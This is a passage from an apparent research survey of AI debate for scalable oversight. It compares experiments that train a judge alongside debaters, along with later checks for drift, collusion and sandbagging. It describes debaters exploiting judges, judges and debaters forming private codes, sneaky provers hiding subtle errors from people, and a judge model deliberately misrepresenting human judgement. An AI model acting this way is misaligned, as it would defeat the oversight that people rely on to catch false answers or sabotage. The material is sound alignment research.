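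Each debater's reward also included a score for its speech from a preference model, which rates text without regard to who wins. With these scores included, the two rewards no longer add up to zero, but the game is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Subtracting the opponent's score from each reward would bring the total back to zero, and it wouldn't change either debater's incentives because each score depends only on the debater's own speech. Further runs showed that the extra score was unnecessary.

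On a random share of the training questions, the judge also learned from the debate it had just read, with the correct answer as its target. The labels entered only through the judge, while the debaters trained to win. As a control, Radhakrishnan trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and labels without showing it any speeches. The two judges had the following accuracy on the validation questions:

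| Training step | Judge that reads the speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

### Why the gain belongs to the judge

Each figure for the judge that reads the speeches is an average over the same set of debaters, from early and late in training, with both sides equally strong. Only the judge changes from one row to the next, so the 4.6-point rise measures what the judge learned. This rise corresponds to the second bracket in the earlier formula for judge drift, which compares a new judge with an old one on the same debates.

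Labels alone did not produce the gain. The blind judge could have learned any hint of the right answer in the wording of the questions, but it did not improve on questions it had not seen. The other judge's lead over it grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points, so training had made that judge better at using the speeches.

Bowman reports that the debaters also improved, by about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 64 percent of debates against an opponent at the starting level. But Radhakrishnan found no strong trend in any judge's accuracy as both debaters got stronger. A difference in strength between the two debaters had a much larger effect on accuracy, though the judge from step 50 was notably less affected by it than the earlier judges.

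The evidence for co-training is encouraging but only moderately strong. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points, although the comparison between judges is more precise because they all judged the same questions. Fifty steps may also be too few for the debaters to find the blind spots of a judge that is also learning.

The judge might even have learned a tell, such as a strained tone in speeches for wrong answers. Testing it on new questions would not reveal this, because the same debaters wrote the new speeches and could have the same tell. Some of the test speeches were the most convincing of up to 16 attempts, which made the test harder. Freezing the judge from step 50 and training the debaters further against it would have been a harder test still.

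### Why some papers call the result negative

Bowman presented the experiment as a success because the system became better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, likewise say that it made the debaters more convincing and the judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues, however, write that it "failed to show significant increases in evaluator accuracy".

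The disagreement comes from asking two different questions. Bowman and Kirchner and colleagues measured the accuracy of the whole system, including the trained judge, and found that it rose. Arnesen and colleagues ask whether a judge becomes more accurate as the debaters become more skilled, because that would suggest that debate will keep working with stronger models. Radhakrishnan found no clear effect of debater skill on judge accuracy. The sentence by Arnesen and colleagues is fair as an answer to their question, but read literally it leaves out the gain from training the judge.

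The missing trend may also be weak evidence against debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5 percent of the time, a gain of about 270 Elo points, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. At the same rate, a gain of 100 Elo points would raise accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably in a test on 500 questions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, judges and debate formats.

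The debaters also differed in what they had left to learn. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story, while Radhakrishnan's quoted roughly the same amount throughout. Quoting more is an obvious way for a better debater to be more useful to a judge who cannot read the story. If that explains the difference, debater skill helps the judge when it brings new evidence into the debate and may help little otherwise.

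### A verifier that learns only from its successes

Hammond and Adam-Day compared debate with other ways of training a verifier together with one or two provers. Under their debate protocol, the provers take opposite sides, and the losses are those given earlier: each prover wants the verdict, and the verifier wants to be right. The alternatives include:

- a single prover that sends one message
- a single prover that answers a series of questions from the verifier
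- two provers with the same goal, whom the verifier can cross-examine

In the larger of their two experiments, Hammond and Adam-Day had a verifier decide whether a Python program met its specification. They took 4,877 programming problems with correct solutions written by people, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into a copy of each solution. The median edit changed seven characters. GPT-4o-mini also served as the verifier, and the stronger GPT-4o played the provers, with messages of at most 150 words. In debate, one prover argued for accepting the program and the other for rejecting it.

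They trained all the models by expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own past outputs that earned a reward. Each of the eight rounds restarted from the original models and used the successful examples from all rounds so far. Every protocol modestly improved accuracy on new programs compared with a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest, at around 11 percent, for the single prover that answered questions and for the two cooperating provers.

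Debate did worse because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this partly to the task, in which the prover arguing for rejection only has to show a bug in one line, while its opponent has to defend every line. The critic that Wells and co-authors trained had a similar effect on their frozen judge.

Here the verifier had labels and could have learned to resist, but the training method used the labels only as a filter. When the verifier wrongly rejected a program, the debate earned no reward and was dropped from its training data. A correct program it accepted one time in ten thus contributed a tenth as many examples as one it always accepted. If the verifier accepts 30 percent of correct programs and rejects 90 percent of faulty ones, its next training set will contain three rejections for every acceptance, even though half of the programs are correct.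 The verifier tended to reject programs even before training, and expert iteration made this worse.

Hammond and Adam-Day changed the method so that in some debates the verifier learned from the true label, whatever its own verdict had been. The share of these debates started at 80 percent and fell steadily to zero. The change greatly reduced the drift toward rejection. It affected the protocols' average accuracy only slightly, raising it for some and lowering it for others, but it reduced their worst failures, measured as the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. Debate improved particularly strongly on this measure.

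Learning from true labels made the verifier trained alone much more accurate but had little effect on the protocols with provers. So part of those protocols' original advantage came from a training method that had held back the lone verifier.

The other experiment used small networks on an artificial task, which was to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic (the same graph with the nodes rearranged). A standard test relabels each node in rounds, based on its neighbours' labels, until a difference between the graphs appears. Hammond and Adam-Day gave the verifier two network layers and the provers five, so the provers could carry out more rounds. Half of the 10,000 pairs were not isomorphic, and about 70 percent of those needed more than two rounds to tell apart. A verifier limited to two rounds could therefore classify at most about 65 percent of all pairs correctly on its own.

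The verifier and provers learned together by reinforcement learning, for 5,000 steps and with ten random seeds. A verifier that questioned a single prover learned to classify almost perfectly, but debate brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, which has an easy solution for a verifier with one prover. The verifier names a node in one graph and checks whether the prover can find its counterpart in the other. This is harder to learn when a second prover is also answering. Adding an opponent can therefore make a good strategy harder to discover, but results from a task with such an easy solution are weak evidence about debate in general.

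### A verifier retrained in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier at intervals, so it counts as a refreshed judge. They wanted to make a model's solutions to grade-school math problems easier to check. The verifier and the prover, which wrote the solutions, were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family.

Each round had two steps. First, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem, using examples from a mixture of the provers from earlier rounds. Then the verifier stayed fixed while the prover trained against it by reinforcement learning. The prover was supposed to produce convincing solutions, which had to be correct when it played the helpful role, half of the time, and wrong when it played the sneaky role, the other half.

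The reward rules had to ensure that a solution suited to the prover's role always earned more than one that was not, and that among suitable solutions, a higher verifier score earned more. If v is the verifier's score, a reward of 1 + v for a suitable solution and 0 for any other would meet both conditions. Unlike a debater, the helpful prover then gains nothing by persuading the verifier of a wrong answer, because the labels ensure that a wrong answer earns less than any correct one. The verifier also reads one solution at a time, which makes the set-up closer to consultancy than to debate.

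The verifier became harder to fool from round to round. This fits the earlier example with longer arguments, where old data had a steadying effect. The helpful prover also solved more problems in later rounds, though fewer than a prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the "legibility tax".

People also checked the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, whose errors had become subtler. Retraining on labels helped the verifier continue to detect these errors even as people missed more of them. A learning judge's accuracy is therefore not evidence that people reading the same arguments would judge them accurately.

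Kirchner and colleagues also prove a version of Anil and colleagues' verifier-first result under looser assumptions about losses and rewards. But they acknowledge that for neural networks they have no formal guarantee of finding a verifier-first equilibrium efficiently. They use alternating updates to look for an approximate, local one.

### A learned judge over a knowledge graph

A judge had learned from debates before anyone tried this with large language models. *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna et al., 2020) used debate to decide whether statements such as "Michael Jordan is a professional basketball player" were true. One agent argued that the statement was true and the other that it was false. They drew their arguments from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The agents took turns presenting arguments,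 each of which was a path of fixed length through the graph, starting at the subject of the statement.

The judge, a small neural network, converted each path into a vector, added the vectors and estimated the probability that the statement was true. It trained by minimising the cross-entropy loss on statements labelled true or false. The agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the judge supplied their rewards by scoring each path separately. According to *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), which describes the same method, an agent earned a high reward when the judge scored its path as strong evidence for its side. The reward therefore depended on the agent's own path and what the judge had learned, not directly on how well the agent answered its opponent.

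Several features of this design make exploitation harder. The agents could follow only links that existed in the graph, so they could mislead the judge only through their choice of links. Hildebrandt and colleagues hid the subject of the statement from the judge so that it would rely on the arguments instead of on what it had learned about the subject. The judge also processed both agents' paths in the same way before adding them up, and nothing marked which agent had chosen which path, so it could not directly favour one agent.

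The method classified statements more accurately than all the baselines on two standard datasets. Hildebrandt and colleagues also asked people to judge statements from the arguments alone. The majority was right on nine out of ten statements and agreed with the trained judge on every one. This is some evidence that the judge and agents weren't using a private code, since people wouldn't have been able to read it. However, the test covered very few statements, and the agents had far less freedom than a debater who writes its own text.

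When Hildebrandt and colleagues tried a more sophisticated judge, a recurrent network that processed each path in sequence, the verdicts were less accurate and the arguments were worse.

### An estimator that is also a player

Guan and Hou trained two language models together in 2026 and reported that debate failed. They tested prover-estimator debate, which theorists designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw among claims that are too hard to check. The prover starts from a claim, such as "this answer to a question about the story is correct", and divides it into smaller claims. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one, ideally one that the estimator got badly wrong, and divides it again. When a claim is simple enough, an oracle decides whether it is true.

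The estimator resembles a judge because it gives probabilities and learns to make them accurate. But it is also a player in the game, and the prover is rewarded for exposing its mistakes. The oracle is closer to a judge, since its rulings determine both models' rewards. Guan and Hou used GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 as the oracle, took a majority vote over several checks, and kept it fixed throughout. Their experiment therefore resembles training two debaters before a frozen judge as much as it resembles training a judge.

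The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and had separate weights after that. The estimator learned at every iteration by minimising the Brier score. The prover learned at every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Guan and Hou call the prover the leader and the estimator the follower, but the prover's reward did not make it anticipate how the estimator would adapt. In practice, the arrangement only trained the estimator more often than the prover.

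Guan and Hou state in their abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria". The training curves do not support the claim that the agents exploited the estimator. The prover's distance from the original model stayed almost flat throughout training, and its average reward was mostly negative. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have changed more and earned a higher reward. Guan and Hou also observe that the prover behaved like a fixed model that sometimes won by chance.

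The evidence for a collapse is not much better. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent, and its Brier score also fluctuated without steadily improving. In a sample debate from a larger model with 3 billion parameters, the estimator gave probabilities close to one half at every stage. It may have been in an equilibrium where it had no better option, or the model may have been too weak to learn the task. The second explanation seems more likely, because the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to divide, and the estimator was uncertain even though it could read the original passage.

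Training was also brief, with runs of at most 100 iterations, so the prover received no more than 20 updates. An 8-billion-parameter version ran longer, for 120 iterations over four days, and its results were no clearer. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not simply a matter of scale, but they also list model size and computing power among the likely causes, and no experiment separates the effects of structure and scale. They describe two baselines, direct answering and a debate with a challenger, but they report only how the trained models compare with a run in which neither model learned.

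The experiment shows that small models with noisy rewards may fail to learn the game at all. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use small models to study collusion or drift, because neither can appear until the players have learned enough to influence each other.

### Newer experiments and shared weights

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) surveys recent work that uses debate to train models. The experiments it names, by Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues, all used frozen judges. The survey includes no experiment that trained the judge together with the debaters, though a newer one may exist. It describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

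None of the experiments in this section used the same weights for the judge and a debater. Multi-Agent Evolve, a system from 2025, uses one model as proposer, solver and judge. However, it has no debaters defending rival answers, so it does not test whether an opponent would disrupt a code between a judge and a debater that share weights.

### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Judge's loss | Source of labels | Weights shared with debaters? | Updates | Outcome |
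|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Supervised loss on the correct answer | Answer key of the dataset | No; both start from Claude 2 | Same run; judge learns from a random share of debates | Accuracy rises from 73.1% to 77.7%; no clear effect of debater skill |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, code | Fine-tuning on its own correct verdicts | Human solutions and inserted bugs | No | Eight rounds, each from the original models | Modest gain over a lone verifier; too many rejections |
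| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs | Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts | Known from how the pairs were made | No | Verifier and provers learn at the same time | No gain from debate |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Comparison of correct and incorrect solutions | Known final answers | No | Verifier retrained each round, then the prover | Verifier harder to fool; people fooled more often by sneaky solutions |
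| Hildebrandt and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Statements labelled true or false | No | Supervised learning for the judge, reinforcement learning for the agents | More accurate than the baselines |
| Guan and Hou (estimator) | Brier score | Larger language models | No; separate copies of one model | Estimator every iteration, prover every fifth | Little learning by either |

Every learner in the judge's column had labels from outside the game, although the labels in the last row came from other models and were noisy. The experiments therefore don't test judges rewarded for confidence or agreement, where the risk of collusion is greatest. They also differ too much in tasks and models for the table to show which loss or schedule works best.

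No published study of debate appears to have trained the same debaters on the same task against both a frozen judge and a co-trained one. Radhakrishnan came close, first training only the debaters and then training the judge as well, but the accuracy figures compare different versions of the judge from the joint run. The judge from step 0 is only a partial substitute for a frozen judge, because it faced debaters who had trained against a changing judge. Debaters who trained only against the step 0 judge might have found more of its weaknesses.

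Hong and colleagues made the nearest direct comparison, between a frozen and an updated reward model, but their policy had no opponent. For prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator first, testing the prover against a frozen copy, and only then updating the two in alternation. A comparison of frozen and co-trained judges would have to give both the same number of labelled debates. Otherwise the co-trained judge could do better simply because it had seen more labels.

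## Tying a learning judge to the truth where labels are missing

Rewarding a judge for accuracy requires knowing the right answer to each training debate. But people want debate mainly for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a long argument contains a mistake. Rewarding the judge for confidence or agreement needs no labels, but it also rewards collusion. Researchers therefore need an external signal, and where they have no labels, they have to take that signal from easier tasks or use a partial one.

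### Carrying the skill over from labelled tasks

To carry out the transfer that Bowman proposed in 2023, researchers would train the judge and debaters together on labelled tasks, freeze the judge, and then train debaters on a new, unlabelled task, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. Because the judge is frozen, it cannot drift on the new task, but debaters can still exploit it.

The plan works only if all of the following are true:

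- Training on labelled debates teaches the judge something about debates in general, beyond the facts and quirks of one set of questions.
- The cues that expose a false argument on the old tasks also expose one on the new task.
- Debaters on the new task can put the decisive evidence into a form the judge can follow.
- Those debaters do not find weaknesses in the judge that the earlier debaters missed.

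The 2023 experiment at Anthropic gives the first premise some support, because the judge improved on questions it had not seen. Those questions came from the same dataset, though, so the experiment does not test the second premise, which is more doubtful. Suppose the debater with the false answer hedges more in story debates because the passage contradicts that answer. A judge trained on those debates would learn to distrust hedging. On an open research question, the more careful debater may hedge more, and the same judge would then favour the wrong side. The fourth premise is doubtful too, since debaters have repeatedly found weaknesses in frozen judges.

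Radhakrishnan, who ran the 2023 experiment, proposed a way to test all of these premises at once. Researchers would gather several tasks with reliable answers and hold one out. They would train the judge and debaters on the others, freeze the judge, and then train debaters on the held-out task, using its labels only to score the judge's verdicts. If the plan works, the judge's answers should become reliably good as the debaters learn to argue the new task well. Radhakrishnan thought the new debaters should probably not share weights with the old ones. This seems sensible, because an old debater could bring along a private code it had developed with the judge.

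Nobody appears to have published such a test. Arnesen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Radhakrishnan's was the only earlier work to train models to debate for oversight, and they used their own judge only on story questions. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and co-authors trained their judges. Radhakrishnan saw the shortage of suitable tasks as the biggest bottleneck. He wanted some tasks in which the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and others in which they are more capable than the judge. He thought the second kind was closer to the situation researchers will eventually face.

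A convincing test would also need to compare the trained judge with an untrained copy that faces debaters trained against it. Otherwise, the labelled training might not be the cause of a good result. The debaters would also have to train for a long time, since some frozen judges did well at first and failed only later. Even a clear success would be on a task with labels, and tasks without labels may differ in ways that matter.

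### Human verdicts on current debates

People can still judge some debates when nobody knows the right answers. A central question in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is what such judgements would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the judge is a model that simulates human judgement. The company keeps training the agent this way during use, putting every answer or action up for debate and updating the agent at regular intervals.

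Buhl and colleagues divide the judge's reliability into two claims. The first is that people's judgements have limited systematic error compared with reality, and the second is that the simulated judge has limited systematic error compared with people's judgements. Fresh human verdicts on a random sample of debates would test the second claim. Suppose the simulated judge and people disagree on 5 percent of debates early in training. In a sample of 400 debates, the standard error of that figure is about 1.1 percentage points, so a later rise to 10 percent would be detectable.

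An exploit that works in one debate in a thousand would be missing from such a sample about two thirds of the time. Training makes winning tactics more common, so the exploit would probably become common enough to notice, but only after the debaters had learned from it for a while. Researchers could then add the sampled verdicts to the judge's training data to pull the judge back toward human judgement.

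None of this tests the human judges. To test them, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with the truth. They acknowledge that the results may not transfer to fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers could check whether judges fall for known biases, but would miss biases nobody has identified. It is also unclear how much systematic error is acceptable.

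The format of the debate can mislead even a careful person. In recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to one part of an argument, and the judge rules only on the small claim at the end. A debater could define a term one way in one branch and another way elsewhere. Each claim might then be true, and someone who saw only one of them would not notice the inconsistency.

Buhl and colleagues also worry that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model it is judging. They would test whether the judge could deceive in this way, but leave open whether such a test would work on a capable judge. Having people check a sample of debates offers some protection, provided the judge cannot tell which debates they will check.

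They worry less about random errors, because they expect these to average out over training. Under their proposed check on finished research papers, for example, the company would use a paper only if it passed all n debates. If the judge passes false papers at random 10 percent of the time, a false paper gets through three debates once in a thousand attempts. But if the paper hits one of the judge's blind spots, it gets through all three.

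### A program that checks one fault

Sometimes nobody can label a whole answer, but a program can check parts of it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two models using such a program. A generator writes a biography or some code, a critic names one fault, and an external validator checks whether the fault is real. For a biography, the critic picks a statement it predicts is wrong, and the validator compares it with Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test case. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0 if the fault is real, and the reverse if not. Training changes the generator and critic but not the validator.

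One check can be enough because an answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. Let R(c) be 1 if the answer meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. The answer is fully correct exactly when

min over c of R(c) = 1.

A perfect critic would always find a requirement with R(c) = 0 if one existed, so checking that requirement alone would be enough to tell whether the answer is flawed. A real critic misses some faults, and the generator then receives a reward for a flawed answer.

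In tests on eight-sentence biographies, training raised the factual precision of Qwen3-8B (the share of its statements that were correct) from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every statement during training reached 0.867 and needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 when the critic selected which statements to check.

Wu and colleagues also tried removing parts of the system, starting from a model with a precision of 0.619:

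| Training | Precision | Correct facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 19.6 |
| Learning critic, random results instead of the validator's | 0.607 | 19.8 |
| Frozen critic, real validator | 0.825 | 17.8 |
| Learning critic, real validator | 0.817 | 21.6 |

Training the generator and critic against each other achieved nothing without a real outside check. With a frozen critic, the generator reached high precision partly by stating fewer facts. In the coding experiments, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent as the generator learned to avoid them. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39 percent.

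These checks are attractive for debate because critics would get no reward for inventing faults, whether by making up a quotation or by condemning every solution. The results of the checks could also serve as labels for a learning judge on questions where the answer as a whole has no label.

However, the generator is rewarded whenever the critic fails to name a fault that the program can confirm. Training may therefore shift errors toward kinds the program cannot check, such as a misleading emphasis or a conclusion that does not follow from accurate figures. A judge trained on the checks could learn to catch wrong dates but still miss wrong inferences. The validator can also be mistaken. Wu and colleagues tested random results, but a consistent mistake may be worse because the generator can learn to exploit it.

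### Panels of judges

Replacing one judge with a majority vote of several helps if their errors differ, but it can make a shared bias worse. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With seven such judges, the figure is 71.0 percent. If the judges all make the same errors, the majority is right 60 percent of the time however many there are. On questions where a common bias leaves each judge right only 40 percent of the time, with otherwise independent errors, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time.

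*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is the most detailed test of panels in debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic, chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Some judged alone, while others then discussed the debate in groups of people or with two language models. For the panels of models, the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs in their instructions.

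| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, after debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Human panel, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Human panel, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Only the three gains from debate among people are statistically significant, and voting seems to have contributed little to them. The researchers formed the voting panels afterwards from people who had taken part in the debate and discussion conditions. Individuals in what appears to be the same pool were right 61.3 percent of the time after reading the debate. Majority voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting four. Discussion did not improve accuracy in the all-human groups, where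 individuals were right 63.0 percent of the time before it and 62.2 percent after.

People's confidence after the debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who were at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time. This fits Bowman's proposal to act on confident verdicts and leave other debates undecided.

Among the models, requiring consensus lowered the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority tended to give way, and they did so more often when they were right. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges given a true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those given a false belief adopted it 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of different models, whose judges also had different personas, showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in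 diverse panels of seven, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any type of panel.

These results favour different models over more copies of one model, and independent votes over forced agreement. But the researchers trained neither the judges nor the debaters. Training debaters against a panel would reward them for exploiting errors that its members share. For example, the misleading refusals that Liu and colleagues found worked on a small Qwen judge and on two larger OpenAI models.

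### When the debaters also have to learn the judge's rule

With any of these signals, the judge still gives some wrong verdicts, and Lechner and colleagues study how much harm those verdicts do. They model debate as online learning, in which questions arrive one at a time. In each round, a Proposer predicts one of two labels for the question and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and a verifier gives a verdict. The verifier is fixed, but the debaters know only that it belongs to a certain class of verifiers. For every question, the Proposer has some way of arguing that would get the verifier to accept the true label whatever the Responder says, but it has to discover it.

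Lechner and colleagues count a mistake whenever the Proposer predicts the wrong label. The debaters see only the verdicts, not the true labels, so they do not know how many mistakes they have made.

Winning is a reliable goal for debaters who know the verifier, but it can fail when they have to learn its rule. In one example with a single question, the Proposer can open with a strong argument or a weak one. The strong argument makes the verifier choose the true label. After the weak one, the verifier chooses whatever label the Responder names. Suppose the Proposer starts with the false label and the weak argument, and the Responder names the same false label. The Proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake forever. The Proposer starts this way with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at least T/4. If the Responder always contradicts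 the Proposer, the expected number is at most 1.5.

A Responder that cares about winning should contradict the Proposer. But Lechner and colleagues assume debaters that minimise their losses in the worst case. A Proposer that already knows the strong argument beats every Responder, so in the worst case all Responders lose every round, and by this measure they are equally good. The remedy is to minimise regret, which counts only the losses a debater could have avoided if it had known the verifier. In any round, either the Proposer gives the true label with an irrefutable argument, in which case there is no mistake, or one of the debaters suffers an avoidable loss. It follows that

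mistakes ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret.

Even regret can be a poor objective. In another example, one special question has an unknown label, which the verifier always reveals. Every other question has label 0, but the Proposer must guess which of two arguments will establish that label, so it loses half of its debates on those questions. The Proposer cannot improve on that worst case, so if it considers only the worst case, it gains nothing by remembering the answer to the special question. If that question keeps coming up, the Proposer can be wrong half of the time, whereas debaters that cooperate to minimise mistakes are wrong at most once.

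Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate may be a promising alternative. The examples are weaker evidence against ordinary debate training, which rewards average results. A Responder trained by reinforcement learning would probably learn to contradict the Proposer, and a Proposer would probably remember an answer that kept winning. The cooperative debaters also start with the goal of minimising mistakes, which is close to the honesty that debate training is meant to produce.

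### Why a few wrong verdicts can be costly

The results on wrong verdicts concern these cooperative debaters, so the harm does not come from bad motives. In a simple example, every question has the same unknown label, and each question has four possible debates. One of the four leads the verifier to the wrong label, and nobody knows which. Most verdicts are still right, so the debaters can learn the label by trying debates at random and following the majority verdict. With one strategy, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debate continues.

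Now suppose that in a third of the early rounds, chosen at random, the verdict is wrong whatever the debaters say. Their total chance of a wrong verdict is then

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

Each verdict is now equally likely to go either way, so the debaters can only guess. Over 3k such rounds, about k of them corrupted, they make 1.5k mistakes on average. This matches the lower bound that Lechner and colleagues prove for the example.

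A third is a large share of verdicts to get wrong, but in harder problems a smaller share can also do disproportionate harm. Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes made by the best deterministic strategy when every verdict follows the verifier's rule. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so the harm need not be much worse than this.

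In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly than k. Suppose d = 10 and the feedback is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, the ordinary learner makes somewhat more than 100 mistakes, while the debaters may make about 1,000. Over a longer run, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches the 1 percent rate of wrong feedback, but the debaters' error rate may stay higher.

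These are worst-case results, so they do not contradict Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random errors will average out. Averaging works well when similar debates recur and the judge's errors on them are independent. A learning judge's errors may not be independent, because it tends to repeat a mistake until an update corrects it. The theorems do not cover that case directly, since they assume a verifier that never learns.

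### Checks for collusion and drift

Checking a judge takes fewer labels than training one. Researchers can mix a few hundred labelled questions into a run and never use them to update any model, but they need to measure the judge's accuracy on them repeatedly. When Kenton and colleagues let the debater Alice give a rebuttal to a weakened judge, that judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the normal judge's did without a rebuttal, and fell about as fast. A single measurement of each judge would have shown the gap between them but missed the decline in both.

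Good results on labelled questions can be misleading if those questions are easier than the unlabelled ones, or if the debaters can recognise them and behave differently. The labelled questions also become a less reliable test when researchers use them to choose between training runs, because the chosen run may do well only on those questions.

A blind judge like Radhakrishnan's, which never sees the speeches, shows how well a judge can do from the questions alone. If a judge that reads the speeches does no better, the debates are not helping it. A large advantage over the blind judge does not prove that the arguments are sound, because a private code between the debaters and the judge would also produce one. Having another model reword the speeches before the judge reads them would break a code that depended on exact phrasing, but not one that depended on which facts a debater chose to mention.

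The earlier comparison of old and new judges reveals more if both judge early debates as well as late ones. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

| | Early debates | Late debates |
|---|---|---|
| Early judge | 80% | 60% |
| Late judge | 68% | 78% |

The early judge's fall from 80 to 60 percent means that the later debates are harder for it, perhaps because the debaters have learned to exploit it. Training has recovered most of that loss on late debates, but the late judge is worse than the early judge on early debates, which would be a sign of forgetting.

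A code between the late judge and late debaters could produce the same numbers, since the early judge would not have learned the code and early debates would not contain it. Testing the late judge with newly trained debaters would help show whether a code is responsible. The comparison also misses any code that formed before the early judge was saved, because both judges would use it. Without labels, researchers can still count how often the two judges disagree and ask people to examine those debates, but this will not find errors that both judges make.

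Buhl and colleagues suggest a check for debaters that hold back. Researchers freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward falls sharply, the opponent had better attacks that it was not using. A steady reward is reassuring only if the judge responds to arguments, because the reward would also stay steady if the judge always picked the first speaker.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose an audit to run before using debate to produce rewards. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and wrong solutions equally, so a judge cannot do well by always accepting.

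| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge's verification rate, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% to 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% to 53% |

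The verification rate is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge's written reasoning checked the solution instead of summarising what the debaters said. In the last two pairs, where debate had no significant effect, this rate fell when a critic took part. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, while the critics in the other three pairs were clearly better. The audit therefore tests whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. Comparing a model's ability to check solutions with its ability to produce them is not enough, because every debater was better at checking than at producing, including those in the last two pairs.

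Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, and both conditions failed together, so they cannot show which condition matters more or fully separate either from general ability. Measuring the critic's accuracy also requires labels, so for an unlabelled task researchers would have to measure it on a similar labelled one. They don't need labels to look for verification by the judge, but a judge may write out a check that does not affect its verdict.

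Elasky and colleagues trained no models, and their critics could agree with a correct solution without penalty. A critic rewarded for defeating the proposer has an incentive to object even when it can tell that the solution is right, and Bob learned to object in such cases. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. A judge that follows its critic this closely could lose accuracy quickly once training gives the critic an incentive to mislead it, so researchers would have to repeat the audit as the critic learns.
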